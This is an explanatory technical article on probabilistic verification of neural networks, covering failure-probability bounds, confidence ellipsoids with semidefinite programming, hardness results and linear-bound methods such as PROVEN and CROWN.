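# Probabilistic verification of neural networks: bounds from confidence ellipsoids, concentration inequalities, duality and scenario optimisation

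## Bounding the probability that a network's output is safe

Probabilistic verification of neural networks is the branch of formal verification that proves statements about how often a trained network behaves acceptably when its input is random. A verifier takes a network with fixed weights, a probability distribution for the input and a description of the acceptable outputs. It returns a proven upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable output. The randomness usually represents noise, whose sources include data quantisation, input preprocessing and environmental background noise (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019, *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*). It can also represent variation across a population. For example, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*,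 consider whether a hiring or credit network's acceptance rate for disadvantaged applicants is at least a given fraction, commonly 0.8, of its rate for advantaged ones.

### The network, the safe set and the margin

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation, to every coordinate. The last layer omits the activation. In a ReLU network the activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a toy network from *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), the input (1, 0) becomes (5, −1) after the first linear step, (5, 0) after the ReLU, and −5 at the output.

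The network f takes a random input X, a vector with n coordinates. Usually X is a fixed nominal input μ, such as a clean image, plus noise. The safe set S is the set of acceptable outputs. It is often a half-space, the set of outputs y with a·y + b ≥ 0, and then the margin g(x) = a·f(x) + b is nonnegative exactly when the output is safe. For a classifier, the natural margin is the score of the true class minus the score of a rival class. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) folds the coefficients of the half-space into the network's last linear layer, so that the margin is itself the output of a ReLU network and S needs no separate handling.

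The failure probability is p = P(g(X) < 0), and the task is to certify that p ≤ ε for some small failure level ε. (Part of the robustness literature uses ε for the size of the noise. The letter for that is r below: the noise radius, the largest change that bounded noise can make to one input coordinate.)

A classifier with ten classes has nine margins, one between the true class and each of the others, and most papers treat them one at a time. The probability that at least one other class scores higher than the true class can be as large as the sum of the nine separate probabilities, so certifying the whole classification at level ε requires stricter certificates for the individual margins, for example nine at level ε/9.

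### A linear example with a known answer

It helps to have one case in which p is known. Take the margin

g(X) = m + w·(X − μ),

with n = 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. All the weights in w are equal and positive. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the margin at the clean image is m = 4σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w.

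If the noise is Gaussian, g(X) is Gaussian too, with mean 4σ‖w‖ and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The output is unsafe when a standard normal variable falls below −4, which has probability 3.2 in 100,000. This happens when the noise averaged over all 784 pixels drops below −σ/7.

A second version replaces the Gaussian noise with uniform noise on [−r, r], which has variance r²/3. Setting r = √3σ gives each pixel the same variance as before. The margin is now a sum of 784 independent uniform terms and is very nearly Gaussian, but its slightly lighter tails reduce the failure probability to about 3.1 in 100,000. The two versions have nearly the same failure probability, but several methods treat them very differently because only the uniform noise is bounded. Since the margin is linear, a method's poor performance here cannot be due to nonlinearity in the network.

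### What a worst-case proof leaves open

Most research on neural network verification concerns worst-case verification, which proves that every input in a given set, however improbable, produces a safe output. This guarantee suits perturbations chosen by an adversary, who needs to find only one unsafe input. It is less suited to random noise, which is not chosen to make the network fail.

In the uniform version of the example, the set to verify is the box in which each pixel moves by at most r. The worst input in the box lowers every pixel by r, which lowers the margin by r times the sum of the weights. For 784 equal weights, that sum is √784 = 28 times ‖w‖. Since r = √3σ, the margin falls by 28√3σ‖w‖, or about 48σ‖w‖, so a worst-case proof would need a margin twelve times as large as the one at hand. The verifier would correctly report that unsafe inputs exist, but the worst input is a corner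 of the box, and the probability that all 784 noise terms are even negative is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, roughly 10⁻²³⁶.

*Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) defines two robustness levels that put worst-case and probabilistic safety on the same scale. The deterministic robustness level is the smallest margin over all possible inputs. The probabilistic robustness level at ε is the largest number that the margin meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. In the uniform example, the deterministic level is about −44σ‖w‖, while the probabilistic level at ε = 0.001 is about +0.9σ‖w‖. The deterministic level can never exceed the probabilistic one, so a worst-case proof of safety also shows that p = 0. When the proof fails, p could still be almost anything. For example, a worst-case verifier returns the same verdict on two of Marzari and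 colleagues' two-input test networks, although an exact count put the unsafe share of the input space at 20.78% for one and 68.05% for the other.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded box contains every possible input, and the set to verify is the whole input space. A linear margin with nonzero weights is negative somewhere in that space, so the verdict is "unsafe" for every m, however rare failures are. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why existing methods for computing a network's output range can hardly handle Gaussian inputs.

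One could truncate the noise at some distance and verify the network on the box that remains. In high dimension, this can discard most of the probability. A box that allows each of 784 pixels three standard deviations either way contains the whole noise vector only about 12% of the time. A worst-case proof becomes informative if we also calculate the probability of the set it covers, and at least one of the approaches below relies on this calculation.

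### Why the exact probability is hard to compute

In the linear example, p can be calculated in one line because a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. With a hidden layer of ReLUs, the margin is generally no longer Gaussian. Each neuron is either active (positive input) or inactive, and each combination of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a region of input space, bounded by flat faces, on which the margin is linear. Computing p exactly requires finding all these regions and integrating the density of X over the part of each where the margin is negative. Two hidden layers of 32 neurons each allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, although many match no input.

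Could a cleverer method avoid the enumeration? Complexity theory gives strong reason to doubt it, at least for networks in general. Deciding whether a single unsafe input exists is already NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. The idea is to build a network out of a logical formula. Take a formula in the form known as 3-SAT: a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, by "or". The formula is satisfied when every clause holds. Let the network's inputs be the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear step turns x into 1 − x, which is negation. For a clause whose three entries have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU suffices to compute

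1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The output layer adds up the clauses. Its value reaches the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so declare that value unsafe.

Every satisfying assignment is now an unsafe input, and vice versa. If X is uniform over the 2ⁿ binary vectors, then p times 2ⁿ is the number of satisfying assignments, so an algorithm that computed p exactly in polynomial time could also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. Few researchers in the field expect that to be possible. Boetius and colleagues conclude that probabilistic verification is #P-hard, because it includes this counting problem as the special case of uniform inputs.

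Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) note in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the count to within a constant factor unless P = NP. Such an approximation would be zero only when the true count is zero, so it would decide whether the formula has any solution. Unless P = NP, then, no fast deterministic method that computes bounds from the weights can be tight to within a constant factor on every network. A fast randomised algorithm with the same accuracy would decide, with high probability, whether the formula has a solution, and complexity theorists think that is about as unlikely as P = NP. The limit disappears if error is measured by absolute difference instead of ratio, and sampling does well by that measure. With 10,000 runs, the observed failure rate almost always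 lies within two percentage points of p, whatever the network, but so few runs cannot distinguish a failure probability of one in a billion from zero.

Hardness results concern worst-case networks, and Boetius and colleagues caution that #P-hardness does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. But an early exact counter by Marzari and colleagues took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours. Most later work computes bounds instead of exact counts.

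### Estimates, analytic bounds and sampled bounds

An estimate is a best guess at p. The obvious way to get one is the Monte Carlo method, which runs the network on N independent draws of X and divides the number of failures by N. The result can be higher or lower than p. In the linear example, 10,000 draws contain no failures about 73% of the time, and the estimate is then zero.

An analytic bound is an upper limit ε on p, computed from the network's weights. It holds with certainty if the assumptions about the input hold. The only probability in the claim is over the network's future inputs.

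A sampled bound, like an estimate, starts from random runs, but its guarantee involves two probabilities. The first is the bound ε on the chance p of an unsafe output, and the second is the sampling risk δ of certifying that bound when it is false. In the simplest case, an engineer certifies "p ≤ ε" only if N independent draws are all safe. If p > ε, the chance that all N are safe is below (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the engineer issues a false certificate with probability at most δ = (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001, about 11,500 safe draws bring δ down to 1 in 100,000. The main theorem of *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) has the same form. If there are enough samples and none has a negative margin, the bound ε on the probability of misclassification holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

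ε bounds how often the network fails, and δ bounds how often the certification procedure produces a false certificate. A tiny δ therefore does not make the network safer. Once the samples are drawn, the certificate is either true or false, and δ describes the procedure over many repetitions.

The word "confidence" can be confusing because some papers use it for ε and others for δ. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports certificates with 99.99% confidence; its bounds are analytic, and the figure means ε = 0.0001. Marzari and colleagues report at least 99% confidence for their randomised approximate counter, where the figure refers to δ. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their upper bound on the unsafe share of inputs is ε = 5.22%, with δ = 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The 99% is therefore not the share of inputs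 that are safe, which the bound puts at 94.78% or more.

Boetius and colleagues call a verifier sound if its proofs are always valid and "probably sound" if they are valid only with a chosen probability. They prefer sound verifiers for uses such as medicine and autonomous driving. This is reasonable, but when the allowed failure probability δ is 10⁻⁵ or less, sampling is not obviously the likeliest source of error, since an analytic bound can also be false if the real noise differs from the noise assumed. The distinction is also not perfectly sharp. Wang and Tsiotras derive their bounds from the weights, but for a general input distribution the last step requires numerical integration or Monte Carlo sampling, and if sampling is used, the bound holds only with a chosen probability.

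A bound is conservative if it can err in only one direction. A conservative upper bound on the failure probability p may exceed p by any amount but never falls below it. Such a bound can be trusted but may not be useful. For example, ε = 1 is a conservative bound for every network, but it is vacuous, meaning that it excludes no possible value of p. Some researchers also use "conservative" as a criticism, meaning "needlessly loose". Weng and colleagues consider worst-case certificates too conservative when something is known about the noise, and Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, expect worst-case guarantees on probabilistic models to be "conservative or vacuous".

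An upper bound alone does not show whether the network is bad or the bound is loose. Li and colleagues therefore compute conservative bounds on both sides of the true probability, so that the gap between them is known. For verifiers that give yes-or-no answers, the related notion is completeness. Wang and Tsiotras call a verifier complete if it confirms the required safety probability whenever the network has it. They classify two well-known analytic methods, one by Fazlyab and colleagues and one by Weng and colleagues, as sound but incomplete.

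### Four approaches

Both of these analytic methods use a relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler object that contains all its possible behaviour. Fazlyab and colleagues enclose the input in a confidence ellipsoid, which contains X with at least a stated probability. They then use semidefinite programming (convex optimisation over matrices) to prove that the relaxed network maps the whole ellipsoid into the safe set. Weng and colleagues bound the margin above and below by linear functions of the input, then bound the probability that the lower function is negative. If necessary, they do this with a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to stray from its mean. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) uses duality. It treats the problem as a constrained maximisation, in which the constraints link each layer to the next, and attaches a multiplier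 function to each constraint. Any choice of these functions gives a valid upper bound. Anderson and Sojoudi use scenario optimisation. They draw N inputs and solve an optimisation problem in which each input is a constraint, with N large enough that the solution meets the probabilistic requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. Even for the linear margin, whose true failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000, the results range from the exact figure to no guarantee.

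## Confidence ellipsoids propagated by semidefinite programming

The method of Fazlyab and colleagues reduces the probabilistic question to a worst-case question over a confidence ellipsoid E that contains X with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability calculation involves only the input, which leaves a worst-case proof about the network. The method uses an ellipsoid because a single quadratic inequality describes it. Quadratic inequalities can also describe a ReLU, so the network and its input fit into one convex program.

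### The size of the ellipsoid

Suppose X has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The ellipsoid consists of the points x with

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ ρ².

The left-hand side is the squared distance of x from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, E is a ball of radius ρσ. The number ρ must be large enough for E to contain X with probability 1 − ε.

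For Gaussian X, the squared distance is a sum of n squared independent standard normal variables. It therefore has the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and ρ² is the (1 − ε)-quantile of that distribution.

If we know only the mean and the covariance, Chebyshev's inequality supplies a larger radius. The expected squared distance is n whatever the distribution, since each of the n standardised coordinates contributes its variance of 1. A nonnegative quantity with mean n exceeds n/ε with probability at most ε, so ρ² = n/ε is always enough. (Fazlyab and colleagues use p for the confidence level and write this as n/(1 − p). Here p remains the failure probability, and the confidence level is 1 − ε.)

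The step from E to a guarantee is a short lemma: if f maps all of E into the safe set S, then f(X) lies in S with probability at least 1 − ε. To prove it, note that whenever X falls in E, f(X) falls in the image f(E), which is part of S. Therefore

P(f(X) ∈ S) ≥ P(f(X) ∈ f(E)) ≥ P(X ∈ E) ≥ 1 − ε.

The second inequality can be strict, because f may also map points outside E into f(E). Every point outside E, including these, counts as a failure in the lemma, so the certified failure level is at least the probability that X lies outside E, however safe the network is there.

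The best certificate comes from the largest E that the network maps into S. Checking this inclusion exactly is NP-hard in general, so Fazlyab and colleagues check it for a relaxed network.

### Quadratic constraints for the ReLU

Let u be the input of a neuron and v = max(0, u) its output. Three conditions determine v completely:

v ≥ u, v ≥ 0, v² = uv.

Since v(v − u) = 0, v is either 0 or u, and the two inequalities force it to be the larger of these.

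A fourth condition links two neurons i and j in the same layer. The ReLU never decreases, and its slope never exceeds 1. If one neuron's input is higher than another's, its output is therefore higher by something between zero and the same amount, which we can write as

(vⱼ − vᵢ)² ≤ (vⱼ − vᵢ)(uⱼ − uᵢ).

This follows from the other three, but including it makes the relaxation tighter.

The method then adds up all the conditions for a layer, each with its own multiplier:

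Σᵢ [λᵢ(vᵢ² − uᵢvᵢ) + νᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ) + ηᵢvᵢ] − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ λᵢⱼ[(vⱼ − vᵢ)² − (vⱼ − vᵢ)(uⱼ − uᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The multipliers νᵢ, ηᵢ and λᵢⱼ must be nonnegative because they multiply inequalities, while λᵢ can have either sign because it multiplies an equation. Every such choice of multipliers gives a true statement about the layer, so the optimiser can search for one that completes the proof.

That choice widens if we know that some neurons never switch within E. For a neuron that is always active, v = u, so the first inequality becomes an equation and νᵢ can take either sign. For one that is always inactive, v = 0, so the second inequality becomes an equation and ηᵢ can take either sign. The pair condition becomes an equation if both neurons are always active or both are always inactive, so λᵢⱼ can then take either sign too. Interval arithmetic, which computes a crude range for each neuron's input, identifies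 some of these neurons in advance.

### The matrix inequality

For a network with one hidden layer, defined by u = W⁰x + b⁰, v = ReLU(u) and y = W¹v + b¹, Fazlyab and colleagues look for a small ellipsoid in the output space that contains f(E). They describe it as the set of outputs y with ‖Ay + c‖ ≤ 1, where the positive definite matrix A and the vector c are unknowns. Its centre is −A⁻¹c.

Collect the input, the hidden activations and the number 1 in one vector ξ = (x, v, 1). Three quadratic functions of x and v now matter, and each has the form ξᵀMξ for some symmetric matrix M:

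- M₁ represents τ[ρ² − (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)], with a multiplier τ ≥ 0. This is nonnegative for every x in E.
- M₂ represents the weighted sum of ReLU conditions, which is nonnegative for every input.
- M₃ represents ‖Ay + c‖² − 1, which is at most zero exactly when the output lies in the new ellipsoid.

The condition to satisfy is M₁ + M₂ + M₃ ⪯ 0, which means that ξᵀ(M₁ + M₂ + M₃)ξ ≤ 0 for every vector ξ. If it holds, then for any x in E with true hidden activations v, the three functions sum to at most zero. The first two are nonnegative, so the third is at most zero and f(x) lies in the output ellipsoid.

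The relaxation gap arises because the inequality has to hold for every vector ξ, including combinations of x and v that the network never produces, and because one fixed set of multipliers has to work for all inputs. The program may therefore fail to prove a true inclusion.

One obstacle remains before a solver can handle the condition. M₁ and M₂ are linear in the unknowns, but M₃ contains the products A² and Ac. It has the form FFᵀ − eeᵀ, where the entries of F are linear in A and c up to constants, and e is the vector (0, …, 0, 1). Write G = M₁ + M₂ − eeᵀ, so that the condition reads G + FFᵀ ⪯ 0. The Schur complement replaces it with a condition on a larger block matrix:

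[ G  F ; Fᵀ  −I ] ⪯ 0.

The quadratic form of the block matrix at a vector (ξ, s) is ξᵀGξ + 2ξᵀFs − ‖s‖². For fixed ξ, this is largest at s = Fᵀξ, where it equals ξᵀ(G + FFᵀ)ξ, so the two conditions are equivalent. The unknowns enter the block matrix linearly, with no products between them.

The volume of the output ellipsoid is proportional to 1/det A, so minimising the convex function −log det A yields the smallest ellipsoid that this relaxation can certify. By the lemma, this ellipsoid is a confidence region for f(X) at level 1 − ε.

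If the safe set is a half-space, the safety question needs no output ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues call this case a straightforward extension and omit the details. The third function becomes −s·g(x), where g is the margin and s ≥ 0 is another multiplier. Rescaling the whole inequality changes nothing, so we can set τ = 1. The squared radius ρ² then enters linearly, and a single semidefinite program finds the largest ρ² for which the proof succeeds. The chi-squared distribution or Chebyshev's bound n/ρ² converts this radius into a failure level.

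### Several layers, and the experiment

For a deeper network, the one-layer result can be applied repeatedly, with each output ellipsoid used as the next input ellipsoid. For this layered version, Fazlyab and colleagues require that no layer be wider than the one before it and that the weight matrices have full rank. A linear map W sends an ellipsoid with shape matrix Σ to one with shape matrix WΣWᵀ. If W maps into a space of higher dimension, the image is flat in some directions, so WΣWᵀ has no inverse and the image cannot be used as the next input ellipsoid. For networks that violate the condition, they refer to a compact formulation that puts all layers into one larger matrix inequality. The layered version solves smaller programs, but each new ellipsoid includes some space outside the true set, and this excess is passed on to the next layer.

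Their numerical experiment uses networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, two outputs, and random weights and biases. The input is Gaussian with mean (1, 1) and variances 1 and 2. For each network, they compute the 95% output ellipsoid and plot it with 10,000 sampled outputs. In a second row of plots, they compare the output ellipsoid with the exact image of the 95% input ellipsoid, which is easy to draw in two dimensions.

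This experiment illustrates the geometry but gives little evidence about scale. The paper reports no running times, and the experiment includes no trained network and no network with a second hidden layer. It also checks no safe set, so it produces no failure level to compare with a true one. The hidden layers are all wider than the input, so adding a second hidden layer to any of these networks would violate the width condition. Most importantly for what follows, the networks have only two inputs, which is close to the best case for a confidence ellipsoid.

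### The linear example in 2 and in 784 dimensions

The earlier linear margin equals m = 4σ‖w‖ at the clean input. Its lowest value on a ball of radius ρσ is m − ρσ‖w‖, so the ball is safe if ρ ≤ 4. There are no ReLUs to relax, and the program for a half-space returns exactly ρ² = 16, so any looseness must come from the ellipsoid itself.

With n = 2, a Gaussian vector leaves this ball with probability e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. That is ten times the true failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000, but still a useful certificate. Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 2/16, or 12.5%.

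With n = 784, neither version gives a useful guarantee. The Gaussian noise vector falls inside the ball of radius 4σ with probability less than 10⁻⁴⁹⁰, so the certified failure level is effectively 1. Chebyshev's formula gives 784/16 = 49, which exceeds 1. The true failure probability is the same in both dimensions, because only the component of the noise along w affects the margin.

A failure probability of at most ε = 0.05 actually requires a margin of 1.645σ‖w‖, in any dimension. The table gives the margin needed to certify the same level with the ellipsoid, and the failure level the ellipsoid certifies at the actual margin of 4σ‖w‖.

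| Dimension of the ellipsoid | Margin needed for ε = 0.05, Gaussian | Margin needed for ε = 0.05, Chebyshev | Level certified at 4σ‖w‖, Gaussian | Level certified at 4σ‖w‖, Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96σ‖w‖ | 4.5σ‖w‖ | 0.006% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 2.4σ‖w‖ | 6.3σ‖w‖ | 0.03% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 4.3σ‖w‖ | 14σ‖w‖ | 10% | 62.5% |
| 50 | 8.2σ‖w‖ | 32σ‖w‖ | almost 100% | none |
| 784 | 29σ‖w‖ | 125σ‖w‖ | almost 100% | none |

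The Gaussian column grows roughly like √n because almost all noise vectors have length close to σ√n. The squared length, in units of σ², has mean n and standard deviation √(2n), so for n = 784 the length is about 28σ, with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ. A ball that contains most noise vectors must therefore have a radius of at least 28σ, even though the density is highest at the centre. Lowering the required confidence barely shrinks the ball, since one that contains the noise only 1% of the time still has a radius of 26σ.

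The radius of 29σ is a problem because the proof has to cover every point of the ball, including the one 29σ from the centre in the direction −w. The probability that Gaussian noise moves at least 28σ in that direction is about 10⁻¹⁷². A typical noise vector has length about 28σ, but this length is spread over 784 directions, so its component along w is only about σ.

For the uniform version of the example, using the ellipsoid can be worse than using no probabilistic reasoning. The noise lies in a box, and the squared distance from the centre to a corner is nr² = 3nσ². Chebyshev's ellipsoid has squared radius nσ²/ε, so it contains the entire box when ε is 1/3 or less. Proving that the whole ellipsoid is safe is then harder than proving that the box is safe, which would be enough to show p = 0. At ε = 0.05, the Chebyshev ellipsoid requires a margin of 125σ‖w‖, compared with 48σ‖w‖ for the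 worst case.

In a network with hidden layers, the large radius also widens the relaxation gap. Over a ball of radius 29σ, the input of a first-layer neuron varies by 29 of its own standard deviations in each direction. Interval arithmetic can classify the neuron as always active only if its nominal input is at least that far above zero. Hardly any neurons will meet this condition at noise levels that matter, so the method loses the extra freedom in its multipliers when that freedom is needed.

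### Other regions, and what an ellipsoid offers in return

A better choice of set can remove most of the loss, because the lemma holds for any set, ellipsoid or not, that contains X with probability at least 1 − ε. In the linear example, we can stretch the ellipsoid without limit in every direction except along w, where it keeps a half-width of 4σ. The worst margin on it is still zero, but it now contains X whenever the component of X along w is within four standard deviations of its mean. The certified level falls to 0.006%, twice the true value, even with 784 inputs.

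The same idea applies to some real networks. The output depends on X only through W⁰X, the inputs of the first hidden layer. If that layer has 50 neurons, W⁰X is a 50-dimensional vector with a known mean and covariance, and it is Gaussian if X is. We can construct the confidence ellipsoid for W⁰X and use the row for 50 dimensions instead of the row for 784, which reduces the radius from 29 to 8.2 standard deviations. This is still five times the 1.645 required for a single linear margin. The reduction also requires a first layer narrower than the input, and the first layer of a convolutional image classifier usually has more neurons than the image has pixels.

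Stretching the ellipsoid does not suit every network, because the gradient of a nonlinear margin changes from one linear region to the next, so there is no single direction w. An ellipsoid that is very long in some directions will reach regions where those directions affect the margin. The best shape is a compromise that depends on the network, but Fazlyab and colleagues do not optimise it and always take the input ellipsoid's shape from Σ.

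The Chebyshev version also assumes less than most methods. It needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, and allows the coordinates to be dependent, skewed or unbounded. But for a single linear margin, the ellipsoid does not make the best use of this information. Applying Chebyshev's inequality directly to the margin gives a bound of 6.25% in any dimension, and the one-sided form, discussed below under duality, gives 5.9%.

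The third part seems to me the strongest: the ellipsoid localises the whole output.

 It shows where f(X) lies with probability at least 1 − ε before anyone has specified a safe set, and it can then serve for many safe sets at once. Consider the ten-class classifier, for which separate certificates of the nine margins had to meet the stricter level ε/9. If all nine margins are nonnegative on the same E, the whole classification is correct whenever X falls in E, so it holds at level ε with no division by nine. (One can also obtain an output ellipsoid by fitting it to sampled outputs, as scenario optimisation does.)

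### Cost, and later work on larger networks

The programs in the experiment are small. With 50 hidden neurons, the block matrix has 55 rows. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and ten outputs would need 895 rows, plus 4,950 multipliers for pairs of neurons. General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods. According to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020), the running time of these methods grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, and their memory requirement with the fourth. The paper estimates that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

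Researchers have since reduced this cost in several ways, all for worst-case verification. One is to exploit sparsity, since ReLU conditions connect only neighbouring layers and so don't involve most entries of the large matrix. A chordal decomposition replaces that matrix with several smaller ones, each covering two consecutive layers, and requires them to agree where they overlap. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, compare relaxations with and without this step on fully connected digit classifiers. On the larger classifier, a relaxation without the decomposition took about 13.5 hours per image, and a layered one took 15 minutes. They also remove stable neurons, which never switch, and this cut the running time of one relaxation by more than half. Neither step would help much with a confidence ellipsoid of the kind above, because a network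 with one hidden layer has only one pair of layers, and few neurons are stable over a ball of radius 29σ.

Dathathri and colleagues instead change the solver. They work with the dual problem, in which every nonnegative choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. Each step needs only an approximate eigenvector, which the solver computes with a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, so memory grows linearly with the number of activations. On a convolutional digit classifier, their method proved robustness for 87.8% of test images, compared with 0.4% for linear programming, and took up to three hours per image. Their networks had 10,000 to 20,000 activations, and the bounds became looser as the networks grew.

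Their solver accepts any quadratic constraint on the input, so it could handle a confidence ellipsoid without modification. One of their tests comes close to a probabilistic statement. It uses the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a generative model that represents each image by a Gaussian distribution over a few latent coordinates. They try to prove that the reconstruction error stays below a limit for all latent vectors in a box whose half-width is a multiple of the Gaussian's standard deviation, and succeed for half of the images at a multiple of about 0.5. A probabilistic certificate would also need the probability of the box, which they do not calculate. It would be small, because a normal variable stays within half a standard deviation of its mean 38% of the time, and ten independent ones all do so less than once in 10,000 draws.

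*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles the largest networks by combining semidefinite programming with bound propagation. Bound propagation carries linear bounds backwards through the network one layer at a time. It is fast, but it treats the neurons separately and so encloses a ball in a box, whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that hold on the ball itself, with one additional parameter per layer. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, the usual bound is loose by an amount proportional to the sum of the absolute values of certain coefficients. The looseness of the new bound is proportional to the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller by a factor of up to √n. On an image classifier with 65,000 neurons, *SDP-CROWN* verified 63.5% of test images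 in 73 seconds each, while bound propagation alone verified 2.5%.

An appendix to the SDP-CROWN paper extends the bounds to ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, which suit independent noise with unequal variances. The paper does not benchmark this extension. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, use it as a baseline for a method that takes such ellipsoids as its input set and follows their rotated images through the first layer exactly. On a digit classifier not trained to limit its sensitivity, the new method verified 90.5% of images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 33% for the baseline. In principle, the bounds can also handle correlated noise, because a linear change of variables turns any ellipsoid into a ball, and the first weight matrix can absorb the change.

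All four of these papers state only worst-case guarantees, but the lemma converts such guarantees directly into bounds on failure probability. If a verifier proves that a ball of radius R around an image is safe, the failure probability under Gaussian noise is at most the probability that a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom exceeds R²/σ².

The radii in these benchmarks show how much noise such a certificate would tolerate. For the digit classifiers, the 2026 benchmarks use radii from 0.15 to 1.0, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A ball needs a radius of 29σ to contain 95% of the noise, so these radii correspond to standard deviations of about 0.005 to 0.034, or one to nine of the 255 grey levels. The upper end of this range is for a network that Chiu and colleagues had retrained to be insensitive to its input, and that classifies only 79% of test images correctly.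 For colour images with 3,072 coordinates, radii of 8/255 to 32/255 correspond to standard deviations of only 0.14 to 0.57 colour levels.

Below its threshold, though, the certificate is very strong. For the radius of 1.0 with 784 pixels, the certified failure level at σ = 0.030 is about 10⁻¹³, far lower than anyone could establish by testing the network on random inputs. At σ = 0.038 the ball contains the noise less than 1% of the time, so the certificate is worthless. In high dimension, a confidence ellipsoid therefore behaves much like a worst-case proof with a radius of √n standard deviations, and the requested failure level has little effect on whether the certificate is strong or useless.

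## Linear bounds combined with concentration inequalities

PROVEN (Weng and colleagues) first bounds the margin above and below by linear functions, and only then introduces probability. This avoids the large radius of a confidence ellipsoid, because the noise in different pixels largely cancels out in a linear function, and a concentration inequality quantifies this cancellation. The linear functions come from worst-case verification and are valid only inside a bounded box of inputs.

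### Enclosing the margin

Suppose the noise changes each coordinate by at most r, so that X always lies in the box of half-width r around μ. Over this box, the input z of any given neuron stays within some range [l, u]. If the range does not include both signs, the ReLU is already linear on it. Otherwise it needs a relaxation. Fast-Lin, a worst-case method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, uses two parallel lines:

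u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

If z ranges from −1 to 3, both lines have slope 0.75. The upper line, 0.75z + 0.75, meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line, 0.75z, meets it only at zero, and at z = 3 it gives 2.25, while the ReLU gives 3.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which lets the two lines have different slopes. Its adaptive version keeps the same upper line but gives the lower line a slope of 1 if the range extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the lower line becomes z, which equals the ReLU for positive inputs, and the area between the ReLU and its lower line shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5. CROWN also covers smooth activations such as tanh, sigmoid and arctan.

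The margin is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, plus a constant. To bound it from below, replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the outputs of the previous layer, so the same substitution works there, and so on back to the input. This yields

g_L(x) = A·x + c ≤ g(x) for every x in the box.

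The opposite choice of lines gives an upper function g_U. The verifier computes the ranges [l, u] for deeper neurons with the same procedure, working from the earlier layers to the later ones. CROWN takes about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons.

The lower function has the value μ_L = A·μ + c at the mean input. Its lowest value in the box is μ_L − r‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If this value is nonnegative, the whole box is safe and the worst-case proof is complete.

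### From the lower function to a probability

If the worst-case proof fails, g_L is still useful. Whenever g_L(X) ≥ 0, the margin g(X) is at least as large, so the output is safe. A failure can therefore occur only when g_L(X) is negative, and

p = P(g(X) < 0) ≤ P(g_L(X) < 0).

The same argument with the upper function gives p ≥ P(g_U(X) < 0), so the method can also prove a lower bound on the network's failure probability. Wang and Tsiotras later used linear bounds in this way on each piece of a subdivided problem.

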